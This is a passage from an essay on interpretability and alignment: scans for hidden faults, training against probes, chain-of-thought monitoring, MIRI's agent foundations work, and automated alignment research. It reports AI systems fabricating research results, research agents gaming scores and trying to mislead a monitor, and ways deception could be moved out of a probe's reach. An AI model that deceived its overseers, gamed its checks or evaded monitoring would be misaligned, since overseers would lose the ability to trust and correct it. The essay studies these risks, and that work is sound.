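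In other respects, the benchmark is easier than a real audit. Every model had a planted fault, so the results don't show how often the investigator would report a fault in a sound one. Sheshadri and colleagues point out that narrow training of this kind changes a small, readable part of a model, whereas a fault that arose during ordinary training might be more spread out. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) also says it is unclear whether tools that help with planted behaviours help with natural ones.

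Even the best success rate is too low for a clean result to reassure anyone much. Suppose that an examiner finds 58% of hidden faults, never accuses a sound model, and starts out thinking that a fault is as likely as not. If she finds nothing, the chance that the model has a fault falls only to

$$\frac{0.5 \times 0.42}{0.5 \times 0.42 + 0.5} \approx 30\%$$

### What the scan leaves out

A scan could miss a fault because it covers too little of the network. Anthropic found more than 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet, a medium-sized model, but Amodei thinks even a small model may contain a billion concepts or more. If so, the researchers had found about 3% of them. The J-lens works best for concepts that have a single word or word fragment in the model's vocabulary, so it could miss the many important concepts that don't.

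The unexplained part of a network can't safely be dismissed as noise, because in the J-lens experiments the patterns that controlled the model's reports were only 6–7% of the whole. An equally small part of the rest could control something else, which is why the short proofs about tiny transformers had to allow for the worst case. Reis and La Cava add that examining every possible pattern of activity under many conditions becomes vastly harder as systems grow.

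Anyone interpreting a network also needs to distinguish a thought from an intention. As Sonnet 4.5 read the emails about the affair, the J-lens listed "leverage" and "blackmail", yet the unaltered model never attempted blackmail. An examiner who treated those words as a plan would have wrongly expected the model to attempt it. Nanda expects the J-lens to be useful mainly for suggesting hypotheses, and to miss important things and raise many false alarms. He adds that basically no existing interpretability technique does better.

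### Training a model to pass the scan

None of these readings come from models trained to fool the scanner. Suppose a developer has a probe that catches nine in ten deceptive models when she uses it once, as a final check. She might be tempted to make the probe's reading part of the training score, so that the model loses points whenever the probe detects deception.

Gradient descent would then change the model to lower the reading. This could make the model less deceptive, or it could move the signs of deception to somewhere the probe doesn't measure. Both changes improve the score equally, just as running to the right scored as well as seeking the coin. The probe caught nine in ten of the models that she trained without it, but that figure doesn't measure how many it would catch among models that she trained against it.

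A developer can make the same mistake without making the probe part of the score. Amodei compares the scan he hopes for to an MRI, which a doctor uses to diagnose a disease and later to check whether the treatment is working. A tumour doesn't change in response to the scanner, but a developer who retrains a model until its scan comes back clean is running her own search, which keeps whatever passes the scan, including faults the scan misses.

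In *AuditBench*, tools that read models' internals were less useful on the models with tougher training against confession, even though that training penalised only what the models wrote. This is only a hint of what would happen if a model were trained against an internal detector, which nobody in that experiment tried.

Gurnee and colleagues showed, however, that training can change what the J-lens reads. They trained a model on what it would say if someone interrupted it during a task and asked it to reflect on ethical principles. The model became less dishonest in the tasks, although they never trained its behaviour in them. The lens now listed words such as "honest" and "integrity" during those tasks, and when the researchers removed the new patterns, most of the improvement disappeared.

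In that experiment, the words accompanied a real change in behaviour. But a developer who has trained a model this way can no longer treat "honest" in the readout as independent evidence of honesty. Reis and La Cava recommend training a model with one kind of method and checking it with another, because a process that relies on one kind throughout may be "doomed to success". This is sensible, but it requires developers to leave some of their best detectors out of training, even if they might improve the model.

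### Written reasoning as a partial window

The same temptation arises with a model's chain of thought, which is much easier to read than its activations. In an October 2025 presentation, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki described a policy of leaving part of the model's reasoning unsupervised, according to Frontier Voices. If developers don't train the model to write good thoughts, its reasoning is more likely to show what it is doing. ChatGPT shows users summaries of the reasoning because their reactions to the full version could end up shaping it. Pachocki called the approach "somewhat fragile".

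Even unsupervised reasoning may leave out important information. Dehaene and Naccache's commentary describes earlier work at Anthropic in which a model's explanation of how it had added two numbers had little to do with how it had actually added them. A new model's reasoning can also reveal less than its predecessor's, as OpenAI found with GPT-6 Astra.

Reading a model's activations after training can sometimes help explain its behavior. In one audit, Claude Opus 4.5 searched for recent interpretability research, and the auditor gave it fabricated results claiming that Anthropic had disbanded its interpretability team. The model ignored them and described research progress that it had made up. Its answer mentioned no suspicion, but the J-lens had listed "fake", "injection" and "fraud" while the model read the results. The model had apparently taken them for an attempt to manipulate it. From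 the answer alone, the auditor could have seen that it was false but would have had to guess why.

### Amodei, Nanda and Yudkowsky

In a 2025 essay, Amodei describes a race between interpretability and the growing intelligence of models. He says Anthropic's goal is for interpretability to "reliably detect most model problems" by 2027. He thinks partial progress is useful, since each advance lets people find more faults. But he considers it basically unacceptable for humanity to be totally ignorant of how very powerful systems work.

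Nanda supports the research but expects less from it. A few weeks after Amodei's essay, Nanda (2025) wrote in *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI* that current lines of research would not produce highly reliable ways to judge the safety of superintelligent systems, "with interpretability or otherwise". He wants interpretability to be one layer of defence among several. He also suggests that people came to see it as the only right approach because they held flawed black-box methods to a standard that they did not apply to interpretability. Wiblin, introducing an interview with Nanda, says the most ambitious version of the research Nanda once hoped for is "probably dead".

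His team at Google DeepMind has changed its work accordingly. It used to try to reverse-engineer networks completely, and now it chooses practical problems on which it can measure progress. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* recommends that researchers start with the simplest methods, such as prompting, probes and reading the chain of thought, and design new ones only if those fail. The *AuditBench* results suggest this is good advice for anyone who has to examine a model this year.

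Some critics think the policy will harm the science. *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* argues that if researchers have to beat black-box methods on every task, the work that survives will be whatever improves the scores, whether or not it produces understanding. A commenter on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* doubted that Newton or Darwin could have said in advance what their theories would be good for. That may be true, but it doesn't help a research team decide which of its unpromising ideas to keep. The objection also matters less to Amodei's hope for a reliable scan within a decade than to the hope for a theory of intelligence.

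Yudkowsky's objection would apply even if the scan were perfect. He argues that finding out a system is planning something terrible doesn't tell anyone how to build one that isn't. The makers could refuse to switch it on, which would be very valuable, but they would be no closer to having a friendly AI.

One reply is that they could keep training new systems until one passed. Whether this would work depends on how often training produces a friendly system. Suppose that a scan passes every friendly system and, by mistake, 1% of unfriendly ones. If half of all systems are friendly, then 99% of those that pass are friendly. But if only one in 1,000 is friendly, the share among those that pass is

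$$\frac{0.001}{0.001 + 0.999 \times 0.01} \approx 9\%$$

The same scan would be excellent for Amodei's purposes if training usually goes well, but nearly useless if Yudkowsky is right that it almost never does. How accurate a scan would have to be depends on how often training goes wrong, which nobody knows yet.

Yudkowsky's objection also assumes that a scan gives little more than a verdict. Knowing why a system misbehaves can help people fix it, and Gurnee and colleagues found a modest example. They had evidence that the model reasons with patterns for things it might say, so they predicted that training it to say different things would change how it reasons. The training reduced dishonesty. This remedy came from understanding a mechanism in a finished network, though that is far from knowing how to build a good mind.

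### Looking for a goal without a theory of goals

People can find out what some things aim at without much theory. Someone who had never heard of a thermostat could open a window, see the heating come on, turn the dial, and discover that the dial sets the temperature the device maintains. Researchers could test a network similarly by looking for a signal that, when changed, redirects the network's actions towards a different outcome in many unrelated situations. Swapping "France" for "China" was this kind of test for a fact rather than a goal, and that one change altered four different answers in the right way. If one change altered a model's aims just as consistently when the model was writing emails, programs and advice, researchers would have good reason to say they had found a goal.

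None of the experiments above did this for a goal that arose in ordinary training. The blackmail experiment removed the model's suspicion that it was being tested but did not change its goals. The researchers counted how often the words "reward" and "bias" appeared as a sign of a planted goal, but they did not change the goal by swapping those words.

A network might also have no single signal to find, unlike a thermostat, which has one dial for temperature, a quantity people already understand. A large model may have thousands of habits that together tend towards an outcome that no part of the model represents. If researchers searched such a model and found no goal, they couldn't tell whether it had none or had one in a form they didn't recognise. To tell the difference, they would need a better idea of what forms a goal can take.

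General ideas about minds have already helped with this kind of search. Gurnee and colleagues took their hypothesis from global workspace theory, a neuroscientific theory that the brain makes a small amount of information available to many specialised processes at once. They used it to decide which properties to test for, and the network had several of them. Nanda agrees that the theory seemed to make useful predictions, but cautions that it is easy to read too much into such a match after the fact. Nobody had used the theory to design the network, but training produced something like a workspace anyway, and researchers who already had the concept could recognise it.

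## Does safe building need a theory of intelligence first?

Finding a workspace inside Claude required a theory only for interpreting a network that was already trained. Yudkowsky wants much more than that, because he wants a general theory of intelligence before anyone builds the machine, so that its makers can know what it will aim at.

### Aiming at the Moon

Yudkowsky's comparison with aerodynamic lift is about design, since someone who understands lift can see why a rigid metal wing would work as well as a bird's. In *Artificial Mysterious Intelligence*, he also compares AI researchers with alchemists, who memorised long lists of things that acids do and complained that the Philosopher's Stone was hard to make. Most alchemists didn't suspect they were missing a whole science. That science made chemists' work much easier and gave them a better idea of what they couldn't do.

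People built working neural networks without a theory of intelligence comparable to the theory of lift. "The Rocket Alignment Problem" (Yudkowsky, 2018) uses an analogy about steering instead. It is a dialogue set in a world where people fly aeroplanes but have no theory of gravity, and hope to reach the Moon by building a powerful rocket and pointing it upwards. A mathematician objects that nobody knows which way to point it. Her institute is studying how to fire a cannonball so that it circles a perfectly round, airless Earth for ever. Her visitor doesn't see why, since nobody plans to travel by cannonball.

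We can solve her problem briefly. A cannonball fired horizontally falls about 4.9 metres in its first second. The Earth's surface curves away by 4.9 metres over about 7.9 kilometres, so a ball moving at 7.9 kilometres a second keeps falling without getting closer to the ground. Yudkowsky's point is that people who can't solve this easy case aren't ready to plan a real flight, although the solution isn't itself a usable flight plan.

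Real Moon missions also corrected their course on the way. *Safety engineering, target selection, and alignment theory*, an earlier essay from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), allows for changing the landing target at the last minute. Course corrections depended on theory too, because navigators had to calculate how far off course the craft would be. A capable AI could be harder to correct because, unlike the rocket, it might resist correction or give false readings.

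### Can a machine trust its successor?

MIRI's equivalent of the cannonball was a programme called agent foundations, which studied idealised reasoners. One problem it studied, which Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff described in 2013, came from Yudkowsky's expectation that an AI would rewrite itself.

Suppose that a machine acts only when it has proved that an action is safe. It wants to build a cleverer successor that follows the same rule. It can't check all the successor's future actions one by one, so it needs a general guarantee that whatever the successor proves safe really is safe. If both machines use the same axioms, the first has to prove, for every safety claim $S$,

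$$\Box S \rightarrow S$$

where $\Box S$ means "there is a proof of $S$". This looks like something any sane reasoner would accept. But the logician Martin Löb proved in 1955 that a system strong enough for arithmetic can prove this statement only for claims that it can also prove outright. A machine that could prove the guarantee for every claim of the form "this action is safe" could therefore prove that all actions are safe, including burning down its own building.

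The machine can verify a successor that uses weaker axioms, but then each generation has weaker axioms than the one before. A later MIRI result partly avoids this problem by using probabilities. In 2016, Scott Garrabrant and colleagues published logical induction, an algorithm that assigns probabilities to mathematical claims as a betting market would. Before calculating, for example, it might give a 10% chance that the 3,000th digit of pi is 3. Over time its probabilities become so good that no bettor with limited computing power can make unlimited profits by betting at those odds while risking only a limited sum. The algorithm also learns, roughly, to trust its own future probabilities. It is far too slow to use, and its guarantees hold only in the long run.

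This was progress on a real problem, but the problem is most severe for machines that act only on proofs, and today's language models don't work that way.

In *MIRI 2024 Mission and Strategy Update*, MIRI's new chief executive, Malo Bourgon, then wrote that it would put policy and communications ahead of research, because alignment research was very unlikely to progress fast enough to prevent human extinction. That summer, abramdemski (2024), in *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding*, reported that MIRI had eliminated the agent foundations team, including his job. A MIRI employee commenting on *MIRI’s 2025 Fundraiser* still considered the team a great success for its time, because its ideas had become basic to discussions of agency. MIRI's decision suggests that the theory's best-known supporters no longer expected to finish it before other people built the machines, but it doesn't show that a theory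 is impossible or unnecessary.

### Is intelligence like momentum or like fitness?

Daniel Dewey published his doubts about the programme in 2017, while working for Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funded MIRI. He agreed that a complete account of good reasoning would be valuable, but thought MIRI was unlikely to produce one that applied to real systems. He also noted that the work had fewer strong supporters among AI researchers than he would expect if it were very promising. He had more hope for AIs that learn from people how to reason. A child learns to guess whether a sum looks right without first studying a formal theory of uncertainty, and an AI trained on human reasoning might learn this in much the same way.

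Language models now estimate and check mathematical claims without using logical induction, which supports Dewey's view about ability. But an AI can learn how people reason without adopting their goals.

In his 2018 essay "Realism about rationality", Richard Ngo, another AI safety researcher, questioned the programme's assumption that an elegant theory could describe ideal reasoning. He suspected that intelligence was less like momentum than like an organism's fitness. Momentum is mass times velocity, and physicists can measure it precisely. Fitness is just as important in biology, but no short formula gives it, because it depends on many details of the organism and its surroundings.

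Biologists nevertheless have useful general theories about fitness. Suppose that a breeder chooses parents that exceed the average on some trait by $S$, and that a share $h^2$ of the variation in that trait is heritable in the relevant sense. The offspring will then exceed the old average by about

$$R = h^2 S$$

If the chosen foxes score 10 points above average for tameness and $h^2$ is 0.35, their cubs should average 3.5 points above it. The same equation works for milk yield and the height of wheat. But it doesn't describe what changes inside the fox or predict what else will change along with tameness.

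A theory of intelligence could have the same limitation. AI companies already use "scaling laws", which predict a language model's loss from its size, the amount of training data and the computing power used to train it. A better theory of this kind might predict how capable a system will become without predicting its goals. To help verify friendliness, a theory would have to cover goals too.

### Legg's theorem

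Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind, gave a mathematical reason to doubt that any such theory could be both elegant and practical. *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?* (2006) studies programs that read a string of 0s and 1s and guess the next digit, with unlimited time and data. A program has learned a sequence if it eventually stops making mistakes. The complexity $K$ of a sequence or predictor is the length in bits of the shortest program for it.

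For any predictor, there is a sequence it always gets wrong, because someone can always write down the opposite of each guess. For example, a predictor might first guess 0 and afterwards guess that the last digit will repeat. It would get every digit of the sequence 1, 0, 1, 0, ... wrong, even though the pattern is simple. A cleverer predictor would learn this pattern but fail on another sequence built in the same way.

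A program for the defeating sequence only has to run the predictor and reverse each guess, so it is just slightly longer than the predictor itself. If a predictor can learn every sequence of complexity up to $n$, the sequence that defeats it must be more complex than $n$. It follows that

$$K(p) > n - c$$

where $p$ is the predictor and $c$ is a constant that doesn't depend on $n$. For large $n$, a predictor that can learn everything up to a million bits of complexity must itself be about a million bits long. Legg concluded that elegant and highly general theories from which someone could build a predictor "simply do not exist". He expected work on very general predictors to become mainly experimental at some point.

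The sequences for which this theorem requires a complex predictor are practically impossible to compute. The theorem therefore doesn't show that powerful AI was always bound to be inscrutable, although people have used it to argue that. Legg also proved that one short, fixed predictor can learn any sequence for which some program produces the $n$th digit within $2^n$ steps, once $n$ is large enough. For the hundredth digit, that allows about $10^{30}$ steps. This predictor is hopelessly slow because it tries vast numbers of programs, but its existence means the theorem doesn't rule out a simple predictor for the patterns anyone is likely to meet.

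The theorem also concerns what a predictor contains before it sees any data, whereas a language model's weights come mostly from its training data. And a long description can still be easy to understand, as with a telephone directory, which anyone can use even though it can't be compressed into a few lines.

Legg's second result is that, beyond some value of $n$, nobody can prove that any particular predictor learns every sequence up to complexity $n$. If such proofs existed, a short program could search for one and output the predictor it was about. That program would need little more than the axioms and the number $n$, and writing down a number as large as a million takes only 20 bits. But the predictor must have a complexity of about $n$, so for large enough $n$ a program that short could not output it.

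Legg estimated that the limit is around $n = 1{,}000$, which is only 125 bytes. But the limit applies to proofs of how powerful a predictor is, so it doesn't prevent a proof that a powerful predictor wired into a lift can never move the lift while the doors are open.

### Can people understand intelligence at all?

Legg contrasted his result with a theory that he considered highly elegant, which Ray Solomonoff developed in the 1960s. Solomonoff's ideal predictor considers every program that could have produced the data so far and gives a program of $\ell$ bits a weight of

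$$2^{-\ell}$$

A 20-bit program therefore counts 1,024 times as much as a 30-bit one. No computer can carry out the whole calculation, but the theory explains why simpler hypotheses deserve more trust. A theory can explain good prediction without being a method for it, just as the theory of lift explains how gulls and airliners fly without being a design for either.

In *Intelligence Isn't Ineffable*, an online supplement to their 2025 book, Yudkowsky and Soares cite Solomonoff's work as evidence that people have begun to understand intelligence. They also point out that people who declare things unknowable have often been wrong. As late as 1903, the physicist Lord Kelvin thought life required a "vital principle" beyond ordinary physics and chemistry.

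The best argument that intelligence has general principles is based on human abilities. Bees have brains specialised for building hives and can't build dams. If people had needed a separate brain area for each task, there might be no general principles. But much the same genes that let people chip handaxes also let them build nuclear reactors, so human brains must contain something that works across many tasks.

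That is good evidence for a shared mechanism but weaker evidence that the mechanism is simple. The immune system, for example, fights many kinds of infections, and biologists understand it through thousands of particulars. A commenter on *Artificial Mysterious Intelligence* similarly argued that some systems are just "a mass of details". Yudkowsky replied that whether compact insights exist is a separate question from whether anyone is likely to find them in reasonable time. He is right, but a theory that takes two centuries to find can come first only if people are willing to wait that long. Yudkowsky and Soares accept this, and see the theory as work to be done after AI development is halted.

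They also concede that a large language model may have no complete short description, because the machinery behind one habit could be spread over a thousand places. They compare this to a log fire. Chemists understand fire well but can't predict which ember will float off first. That understanding is enough for many purposes, but in a dry forest it matters a great deal where the embers go. Similarly, a general theory of intelligence could leave out the details that make a particular AI dangerous.

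### Opaque knowledge, readable values

Perhaps people need to understand only part of a friendly AI. On one reading of the early plans, its programmers would design the rule by which it learned facts and the values by which it judged outcomes. Nobody expected them to type in each fact, such as that tyres are usually black. The AI's model of the world could then remain a set of numbers that people can't read. This division seems sensible, because an AI that knows more than its makers will always have beliefs that they can't check.

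A design that keeps goals and planning separate would also avoid Armstrong and Mindermann's problem of telling them apart, because its designers would already know which is which.

However, the values have to refer to something in the AI's world-model. If the AI is meant to keep patients healthy, its makers have to connect that aim to whatever represents a healthy patient there. If they can't read the world-model, they may instead choose something that usually accompanies health, such as being discharged from hospital. They would have to read at least the parts of the world-model that the values refer to, and make sure that those parts kept their meaning as the AI learned.

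Today's language models don't have a separate part for values. Someone would have to design a different kind of system, or find the equivalent of the values inside a trained network and replace it.

### Medicines, boilers and foxes

People have made many things reasonably safe without a theory of how they work. In a 2019 article about black-box medical decisions, the philosopher Alex John London argued that medicine often works this way. Doctors prescribed aspirin as a painkiller for most of a century before anyone knew how it worked, and they still don't fully understand why lithium steadies people with bipolar disorder. In both cases they relied on evidence that patients did better with the drug.

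A plausible mechanism can even mislead people. In the 1980s, many doctors gave heart-attack survivors drugs that suppress irregular heartbeats, expecting to save lives because these heartbeats often precede sudden death. When researchers compared two of the drugs with dummy pills, 63 of 755 patients on the drugs died over an average of about ten months, compared with 26 of 743 on dummy pills, even though the drugs did suppress irregular heartbeats.

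Trials work because researchers can compare many similar patients, and because a pill has the same chemistry in a trial as in a pharmacy. Doctors can also stop using a drug that turns out to be harmful, but it may have done serious harm by then. The maker of thalidomide, a sedative first sold in West Germany in the 1950s, hadn't properly tested it for use in pregnancy, and roughly 10,000 children were born with serious damage before companies withdrew it.

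Trial results don't last as long when the target adapts. Penicillin was very effective against staphylococcus bacteria in the early 1940s, but within about a decade many hospital strains could resist it. The bacteria evolved resistance without understanding the drug, because it killed the vulnerable ones and left the others to multiply, much as Ofria's test did with his digital organisms.

Steam engines also came long before the theory that explains them. Thomas Newcomen built a working engine in 1712, and Sadi Carnot published the founding work of thermodynamics in 1824. Carnot's theory leads to a limit on the share of heat that any engine can turn into work:

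$$1 - \frac{T_{\text{cold}}}{T_{\text{hot}}}$$

The temperatures are measured from absolute zero. An engine with steam at 150°C and a condenser at 40°C can turn at most about 26% of its heat into work. This is a valuable general result, but engineers can't use it to predict whether a boiler's rivets will hold.

Boilers went on exploding long after 1824. In 1865, an explosion on the steamboat *Sultana* killed more than 1,100 people. Engineers made boilers safer with valves, inspections and better construction, and by testing whether they could hold water at well above their working pressure. They also learned from many burst boilers, which had not behaved any differently when inspected. This example is evidence against the need for a general theory, but not against the need for understanding, because the engineers had to know about iron and joints more than about heat.

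Breeders have changed animals' behaviour without understanding what caused it. In 1959, the Soviet geneticist Dmitry Belyaev began breeding foxes for tameness. His team tested how the foxes reacted to a person who offered them food and tried to touch them, and bred from the calmest. Within about six generations, some cubs whimpered for attention and licked their handlers. The breeders had many foxes to compare, and a fox wrongly judged tame could do no worse than bite someone. The foxes also had no reason to pretend to be tame until they were let out of their cages.

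These conditions hold only partly for AI.

| What made trial and error work | Today's AI models | An AI far more capable than its testers |
|---|---|---|
| Many similar cases | People use one model billions of times, but its copies share the same faults and the next model may differ | Experience with weaker models may not carry over |
| Survivable failures | So far, people have been able to contain the damage | One failure could be too large to correct |
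| Nothing that adapts to the test | Models often recognise tests, and developers retrain them until they pass | It could work out what its testers want to see |

The historical examples therefore support trial and error for most of what AI companies do now. They don't refute Yudkowsky's claim about superintelligence, because none of them involved something that could adapt deliberately and cause an irreversible disaster. But they also don't show that a general theory is the only remedy. People could instead try to restore the conditions that trial and error depends on, by making tests harder for an AI to recognise or by keeping failures small.

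### Copying a trustworthy person

An accurate copy of a kind woman's brain, usually called an emulation or an upload, would come with a record of her behavior that could stand in for a theory of how the copy works. She may have spent 50 years among people who could observe her when she didn't think she was being tested.

However, her record covers only ordinary human life. In the comments on *MIRI 2024 Mission and Strategy Update*, one critic of uploading worries that even the nicest person could accidentally destroy humanity if she became superintelligent and lived through millions of subjective years. Running at a million times normal speed, she would experience a million years in one calendar year. If she had a one-in-a-million chance of doing something irreparable in each of those years, her chance of avoiding it for the whole million would be about 37%.

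A supporter replies that a wiser mind would also be better at avoiding mistakes, and that people could upload many minds and improve them slowly together, so that none gained too much power. Both sides agree that an upload would probably be safer than an AI made by machine learning, but disagree about how far the original person's track record still applies once the copy has changed.

Yudkowsky and Soares themselves favour something like this. According to a footnote to the MIRI update, they think people should stop trying to align AI at their present level of ability and first enhance human intelligence, perhaps by uploading, so that smarter people could work out alignment. This plan still requires the theory before the AI, but people could enhance someone they already trusted before they had the theory.

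Copying a human brain isn't a realistic plan for this decade. In 2024, researchers published a wiring diagram of an adult fruit fly's brain, which has about 140,000 neurons, whereas a human brain has about 86 billion. A wiring diagram is also far from a working copy.

### Leaving the research to AI

AI systems might do the missing research much sooner. Anthropic has tried this on a small scale. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, gave AI agents ten faults to correct in small open models. The faults included deception, agreeing with users' mistaken beliefs, and vulnerability to jailbreaks, which are tricks that get a model to help with harmful requests.

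For each fault, five agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. In each round, an agent would:

1. Read a survey of earlier research and a leaderboard of the methods tried so far.
2. Choose a method and write a short paper about it before seeing any results.
3. Submit the code to a monitor, also built on Opus 4.8, which rejected forbidden shortcuts such as copying a stronger model's answers.
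4. Train the small model for about 30 minutes on one chip and send it to a separate program for scoring.

The score for each benchmark was the share of the gap to perfection that the method had closed:

$$\text{closed} = \frac{\text{score} - \text{baseline}}{\text{optimum} - \text{baseline}}$$

A model that improves from 40% to 70% has closed half the gap to 100%. The agents tried to raise the geometric mean of this fraction over three to five benchmarks. That mean is zero if any benchmark shows no improvement, so the agents could not do well by specialising in one test. For example, a method that closed 90% of the gap on two benchmarks and none on a third would score zero, although its ordinary average would be 60%.

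The leading methods for all ten faults also improved results on a benchmark the agents never saw, and the methods chosen for further testing worked on larger models. When the agents had only one benchmark to improve, their gains didn't carry over. As with the coin in CoinRun, more varied tests made it harder to score well for the wrong reason.

Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures* reports that Claude's best method closed 85% of the gap for deception, compared with an average of 20% for six human researchers. Claude's best method did only 20% better than the best human proposal. The human researchers also had a single attempt each, while the agents could revise their methods repeatedly. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the agents' result is biased upwards because it is the best of about 150, and they don't consider this a direct comparison.

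They also had Claude Sonnet 5 prepare training data for an early version of the more capable Opus 4.8. After about 60 hours, the trained version scored 65% in an automated audit of the ten faults, close to the released model's 72%. The early version had already had some alignment training, so this isn't a clear case of a weaker AI aligning a stronger one. Sonnet 5 was also trying to improve the score in that kind of audit, so the result is weaker evidence about faults the audit doesn't cover.

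The study first appeared as *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, and the narrower title of the later version suits it better. The agents corrected faults that people had already defined and could measure, without looking for a theory. Of their methods for correcting the habit of agreeing with users, 98% used one published technique, which trains a model on its own better answers. The agents were closer to Belyaev's breeders than to Newton, though much faster. Chen and colleagues say that such agents would have nothing to measure if a fault were unknown or very rare.

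The researchers also detected cheating in 39 of the agents' 1,601 attempts. Usually an agent had only resubmitted the same method to get a higher score by chance, but in eight cases it had tried to mislead the monitor. The researchers caution that these agents weren't trying hard to avoid detection.

The obvious objection is that people would have to trust the AI that does the research before they had solved the problem of how to establish that an AI can be trusted. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) describes a plan in which a first agent helps to show that a second is safe, the second does the same for a third, and so on. If the first agent is secretly working against its makers, it can sabotage every later step.

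In the paper, Bowkis and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute argue that the plan could fail even if every agent is honest. Someone has to decide what a test on a weaker model implies about a stronger one, and how much ten studies prove if they share an assumption. Nobody can look up the answers, and people are systematically bad at judging such questions. If developers train agents to produce research that reviewers approve of, the remaining mistakes will be the ones reviewers tend to miss. Human scientists make such mistakes too, and experiments usually expose them eventually, but a mistake in alignment research could go unnoticed until a dangerous AI is released.

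*Automating alignment may be harder than automating capabilities*, a note written for the same institute's alignment team, suggests that this could also slow safety research relative to other AI research. An agent trying to make a model better at programming can safely try something, see whether it works and adjust, but an agent trying to make a superintelligence safe may have no harmless way to do that.

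People can check some research without trusting whoever did it. Joe Carlsmith argues in *Can we safely automate alignment research?* that AIs could start with experimental work, which resembles normal science, and use it to develop better ways of evaluating the rest. Mathematics is even easier to check, because a proof-checking program gives the same verdict whoever wrote the proof. This could revive the kind of theory that MIRI gave up on for lack of time. In June 2026, several researchers from the UK institute and from Timaeus, a research group that applies a mathematical theory of learning to alignment, announced a non-profit, *Sequent*, since renamed *Resolution*. They plan to automate both theory and experiments, and expect theory to make more automation possible by helping them choose between research directions.

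Geoffrey Irving, its chief scientist and Bowkis's co-author, expects that once models surpass human intelligence, they will increasingly determine the feedback that trains their successors. Until then, according to *Geoffrey Irving on how to solve alignment*, people can usually tell whether a model's work is good. After that point, a simple program could still check proofs, but people would have to decide whether a theorem's definition of "safe" matched what they meant by it.
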